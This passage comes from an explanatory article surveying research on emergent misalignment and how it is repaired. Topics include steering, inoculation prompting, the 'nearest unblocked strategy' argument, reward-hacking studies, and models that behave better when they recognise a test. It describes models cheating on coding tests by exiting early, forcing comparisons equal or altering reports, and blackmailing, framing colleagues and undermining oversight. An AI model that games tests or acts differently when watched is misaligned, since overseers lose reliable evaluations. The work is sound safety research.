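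Steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests. With hallucination steering, the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.3% to 4.4% on one benchmark. With sycophancy steering, the rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run. Like the changes in untargeted stereotypes, these are side effects on a different behaviour, so they aren't evidence that the model found another way to be sycophantic.

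In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the shortcut experiments. They trained a small model on maths problems in which the user always proposed the right answer, so agreeing worked as well as checking. They then tested it on problems in which the user proposed a wrong answer. With a steering vector built from prompts close to the task, the model almost stopped agreeing with wrong answers, without losing accuracy. A vector built from more general prompts worked less well, so the method depends on finding a direction that matches the shortcut.

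In theory, preventative steering should cause less substitution than blocking because it removes the pressure to learn the trait by any route. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their penalty gave a better balance than steering between reducing misalignment and keeping the narrow task. A fairer test of substitution would train with steering for as many epochs as misalignment took to return under the penalty, and then search for new features.

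### One direction or several

How easily misalignment can bypass a blocked direction depends partly on how many other directions can produce it. Wang and colleagues searched 2.1 million sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-4o and found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation also separated every misaligned model they examined from the aligned ones.

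Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm. Strengthening one of these increased factual errors, while strengthening the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. Different training data activated different mixtures of the ten features. A repair aimed only at the toxic persona would therefore leave other features that training could strengthen.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature caused as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers to be misaligned, and steering single features returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment.

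Different fine-tunes of one model also change it internally in much the same way. Nadaf compared models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and found that their activations shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, versus 0.11 for random changes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three fine-tunes of a smaller model shared three of their five most important attention heads.

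However, other results suggest that misalignment involves a small group of related directions, not just one shared direction. When Nadaf removed his subspace from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only 36%. Drake and Eberstadt removed a single direction from a 32-billion-parameter model, which cut misalignment from 21% to 10%. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), keeping more dimensions of the steering vector increased the misalignment that steering caused in a 27-billion-parameter model.

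The training method also affects how much misalignment emerges. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code by training a limited set of added weights, the persona grew stronger and 3.4% of answers were misaligned. Updating all the weights moved the model away from the persona and reduced the misaligned share to 0.3%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *An Emergent Mirage* that emergent misalignment is brittle and that some apparent changes reflect surface properties of the data, such as answer length.

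### The same behaviour under other prompts

Misalignment can also survive a repair without a new direction if it appears only in response to certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Under 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the insecure-code data.

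They found the same problem with inoculation prompting, a version of preventative steering that uses words instead of vectors. Developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts and remove it afterwards. The model then behaves well on standard questions, but prompts that resemble the instruction can bring the misalignment back, even if they mean the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that brought it back most strongly put the model in an internal state close to its state during training.

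Samyani and colleagues compared steering with inoculation on this point. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on obvious lies showed less misalignment under such prompts with steering than with inoculation. Another model, trained on examples of cheating, showed about the same amount with either method. The effects were small, since even without a repair only 2.6% and 1.4% of answers to standard questions were misaligned. A commenter objected that eight questions are too few to establish differences of that size.

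GRASP's 0% rate also comes from eight standard questions, each answered 100 times. This result makes a large amount of ordinary misalignment unlikely, but it does not rule out misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

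## Misbehaviour repaired after training

Blocking a concept during fine-tuning works only if someone foresees the misbehaviour. Developers often notice it only after training, and then try to train it out. According to an old argument in AI safety, such patches will keep failing because the system will switch to whatever misbehaviour the latest patch doesn't prevent.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

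Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a version of the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. Suppose a system picks whichever option scores highest by some criterion. If the designers forbid that option, the system picks the next best, which is probably very similar, since whatever made the first option score well tends to make similar options score well too.

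The entry's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness, and each patch to it seems to work until the AI can think of more options. It tells jokes and takes out the rubbish until it becomes capable enough to think of giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it plans to use cocaine, and then a new drug that is not on their list. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it considers paying humans to do it, and later an advertising campaign for heroin.

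In symbols, the system starts with a criterion Uᵢ whose best option, Xᵢ, is harmful. The programmers add a penalty Pᵢ, which gives

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

The best available option under Uᵢ₊₁ looks acceptable at first. When more options become available, the best one resembles Xᵢ but falls just outside the region that Pᵢ penalises.

Partial patches work poorly here because the system acts only on its top-ranked option. If ten harmful options outrank the intended one, forbidding nine of them leaves the system to choose the tenth. Partial patches can work better in a classifier, where the influences of shortcuts add up. In Alavi's model of the car images, the intended feature only has to outweigh the shortcuts that remain.

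The argument assumes that the system still gains from the forbidden result, that other routes lead to it, and that the patch covers only the routes its designers saw.

A trained heuristic need not meet the first premise, because a heuristic is not a goal. A cow classifier that responds to grass does not have grass as a goal, and with frozen weights it will not develop a replacement when someone switches off the grass features. But Arbital's version covers any search that, when blocked at one solution, may find a similar one that meets the same criterion. Training is a search of this kind, for weights that lower the loss. It may therefore replace a patched shortcut with a similar one if it continues after the patch and the blocked behaviour would still lower the loss. Both conditions held when Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised misalignment features, and the misalignment came back. Preventative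 steering is meant to stop the behaviour from lowering the loss. A language model working as an agent can also search while it runs, by trying one approach after another, so even a model with frozen weights can meet the premise.

Other routes exist only in some cases. Arbital contrasts the real world with noughts and crosses, where anyone can check every square and confirm that no other can replace the centre. When Ravichander and colleagues planted only one shortcut, their classifiers had no second one to use. Llama-3.1-8B, however, had other features that could produce misalignment.

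The third premise fails if the system learns the general rule behind its patches. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. When it is told not to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, and so on for each colour. The essay suggests that the robot could instead treat the patches as examples and infer that it should not break vases. It might even infer from rules about cats, paintings and drunk owners that it should not imprison children. The essay leaves open whether this can work.

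One commenter there noted that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, which would favour "don't break vases" over a list of colours. Another replied that this fails when the unintended rule is simpler. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits the data and is simpler than anything the people had in mind. The experiments on text classifiers also suggest this, because the model switched almost completely to the hidden cue on tasks it could not learn.

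A commenter on Arbital agreed with the reasoning but doubted its relevance, arguing that sensible people will not build a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions, because the design looks so hopeless. Yudkowsky expected advanced systems, including those designed to seek human approval, to end up maximising something over a rich set of options anyway. Arbital recommends giving an AI a limited set of approved strategies instead of allowing everything except a list of forbidden ones.

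### A model that learned to cheat

Current practice partly resembles the design that the commenter thought nobody would build. Developers train language models to earn rewards, then train them further to correct behaviour the developers dislike. The rewards are imperfect, so a model can sometimes earn them without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents in its training data, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program with a success code before any tests ran, another made every comparison return equal, and a third altered the test report. Other researchers have since partly reproduced the experiment.

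The models learned to cheat, and the effects spread well beyond coding. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that the models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to undermine oversight. This is emergent misalignment, as with insecure code, but it came from the models' own attempts at a task rather than from a dataset of bad answers.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests. On tests where the model worked as an agent, up to 70% of the original misalignment remained, depending on the test.

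This looks more like a partial repair than a substitution. The model already misbehaved as an agent before the safety training, so that misbehaviour did not replace what the training removed. Safety training that consists only of conversations has no examples that distinguish "behave well" from "behave well in conversations", so it does little to make a model learn the first rather than the second. Yudkowsky's third premise is enough to explain the failure, because the repair covered only the kind of situation in the training data.

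Dubiński and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of the same type. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions and scored about the same as the original model on a truthfulness test. When a system prompt asked for answers as Python strings, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions. These misaligned answers came mostly in response to two of the eight questions.

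The 0.41% is a share of all answers, while the 70% is a share of the misalignment present before the repair, so the two are not comparable. But 0.41% is small, and the later training removed most of the problem even with the cue present. The repair looked slightly more complete on the standard questions than it was.

### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but Dubiński and colleagues report that its wider misalignment fell by 75–90% and that Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

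The proposed explanation, which resembles the persona account of insecure code, is that a model learns in pretraining to associate cheating with bad character. Rewarding cheating therefore also strengthens the bad character, unless the prompt gives an innocent reason for cheating. Like preventative steering, such a prompt removes the pressure to learn the bad character, but the model still cheats, and that has to be fixed separately.

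Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so models had to cheat to pass. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, eight from an automated audit and two from scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat without any repair scored 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs. Models whose prompts described cheating as aligned behaviour scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

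They then tried to give the model this permission in advance, so that the permission would still work if someone else ran the later training. They fine-tuned Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Afterwards the model described cheating favourably, defended that view in debates and rated its own cheating more highly, so the repair had worked by every measure of belief they used.

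The same reinforcement learning then made this model more misaligned than the one without the documents. Its scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than those in the five earlier runs. Of the 126 ways to split the nine runs into groups of five and four, this one gives the largest difference. The documents had already made the model more likely to use blackmail before it learned to cheat, but the difference persisted when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out.

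A further experiment by Jose and Stastny suggests why. They wrote documents linking cheating to consequentialist ethics, a connection the model had not previously made. After learning to cheat, the model trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. So the documents could create a new association, but they did not override the old one between cheating and misalignment and may even have strengthened it. The result comes from one model and one set of tasks, and Jose and Stastny note that much more of this training might work better.

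Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute got less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. With hints in the prompt, all four learned to cheat under most settings, but wider misalignment varied by model and test. One of the most misaligned models framed a colleague in 65% of trials but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on each of three other tests.

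Inoculation prompting showed no clear benefit in experiments by Golechha and colleagues. In the 7-billion-parameter model, misalignment on two tests was highest with inoculation prompts. But they ran each prompt only once, and they used a training penalty that they later found tends to reduce misalignment, which leaves less for a repair to remove.

They suggest that weaker open models may associate cheating with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does, so a prompt would have less of an association to interrupt. But Llama-3.3-70B is also an open model, and it showed both the misalignment and the benefit of the prompt.

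As in the earlier inoculation experiments, a context that makes bad behaviour acceptable during training can later trigger misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Afterwards, 7.1% of the model's answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose, compared with almost none on standard questions. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

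In a more extreme case, training data led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used a particular format. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. Using the same instruction at test time brought the rate close to 100%. In some runs, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back.

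MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the inoculation prompt, so the 75–90% reduction does not show how the models behave when a prompt resembles it. Their training may have made such triggers weaker, since the models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both factors in fine-tuning on obviously false trivia answers:

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers when the inoculation prompt returns |
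|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, another model's answers | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1, its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers with reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers with reasoning included | 3.1% |

Both factors helped, but neither removed the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar limit when they took saved attempts, rewrote the prompts to permit cheating, and fine-tuned a model on the result. This did not prevent misalignment, especially on agentic tests.

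### When a model recognises a test

Researchers judge all these repairs by testing the model, but a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in real use. Signs of a test could then work as a shortcut, because they correlate with when bad behaviour is penalised.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include safety tests based on looking inside the model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger over training. They were active when the model read invented emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these representations with activation steering, the model said much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases misbehaved more.

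Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Suppression modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere, according to the result quoted by the commentator Zvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In the next version, Opus 4.7, Anthropic found a slightly larger effect on deception and important omissions than in earlier models, but still called it modest.

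Anthropic gives two readings of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in tests. Alternatively, suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere, so suppressing it removes useful information, as in overcorrection. Zvi remarks that it should not be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to apply the same suppression to real attempts at misuse. If the model then cooperated more, that would favour the second reading.

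The experiment could also understate the effect. Zvi notes that steering made the model say less about being tested, but in at least some measurements had little effect on its unspoken awareness. If the model still recognised the tests, its behaviour under steering is not a reliable guide to its behaviour in real use.

Test recognition has since become more common. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, a judge model scored audit transcripts using evidence from Mythos's internals. The judge linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card offers little or no estimate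 of how test recognition changes the model's behaviour. A choice shaped by test recognition could be better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made.

Changing the cue directly gives a more interpretable measurement. In a quick experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude models often cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This measures reliance on the cue in the same way as swapping pronouns in a biography. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one artificial task, which they chose as the most telling.

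Training the representation away, which these results may tempt developers to do, is riskier than suppressing it for a measurement. Suppression leaves the weights unchanged, so a misleading result does little harm and researchers can test the original model again. Training changes the model that people will use, and if suspicion helps that model notice misuse, removing it could make the model less safe. Training against a detector can also teach a model concealment instead of honesty. A low reading would no longer be independent evidence, because the training would have aimed to produce it.

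### Interpretability as a training tool

The same concern lies behind a wider dispute over using interpretability findings as training targets. Much of the dispute is about Goodfire, a company founded to develop and apply interpretability. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes current training as expensive guesswork, in which developers choose data and objectives, train the model and only then find out what it learned. Goodfire wants to use interpretability to shape what a model learns during training.

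Critics call training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and training on interpretability* summarises their objection that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. They want to keep such techniques as a held-out test, for the same reason researchers do not train a classifier on its test set. Some also worry that companies may adopt any method that improves their models unless someone has already shown that it damages the tools for checking them.

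Supporters of training on internals reply that all training optimises an imperfect proxy. A reward model is much like a linear probe on a language model's final layer, so they see no principled reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Some goals, such as giving a good answer for the right reason, may also be easier to specify inside the model. Supporters also doubt that training on internals would sacrifice much, since interpretability does not yet provide a lie detector that developers can trust.

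They also argue that an intervention does not have to withstand unlimited pressure. If the training data allow an acceptable solution, bypassing the intervention only has to be harder than learning that solution. This fits the success of concept ablation fine-tuning on insecure code, but it is less reassuring when the task itself encourages the blocked behaviour, as in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment.

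The form of the intervention may matter too. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* describes Goodfire's approach as splitting the training gradient into meaningful components and choosing which to apply, instead of penalising a detected thought. The writer is unsure whether this avoids the problem. The nearest evidence from emergent misalignment is mixed, since GRASP's change to the gradient worked well on standard questions but Nadaf's hardly helped.

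Training against an interpretability finding does not necessarily make the tool that produced it useless right away. For example, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's feature search still worked after misalignment returned. Even supporters of such training are warier of repeating it with a new detector each time the old one stops working, because every round puts more pressure on the model to become unreadable.
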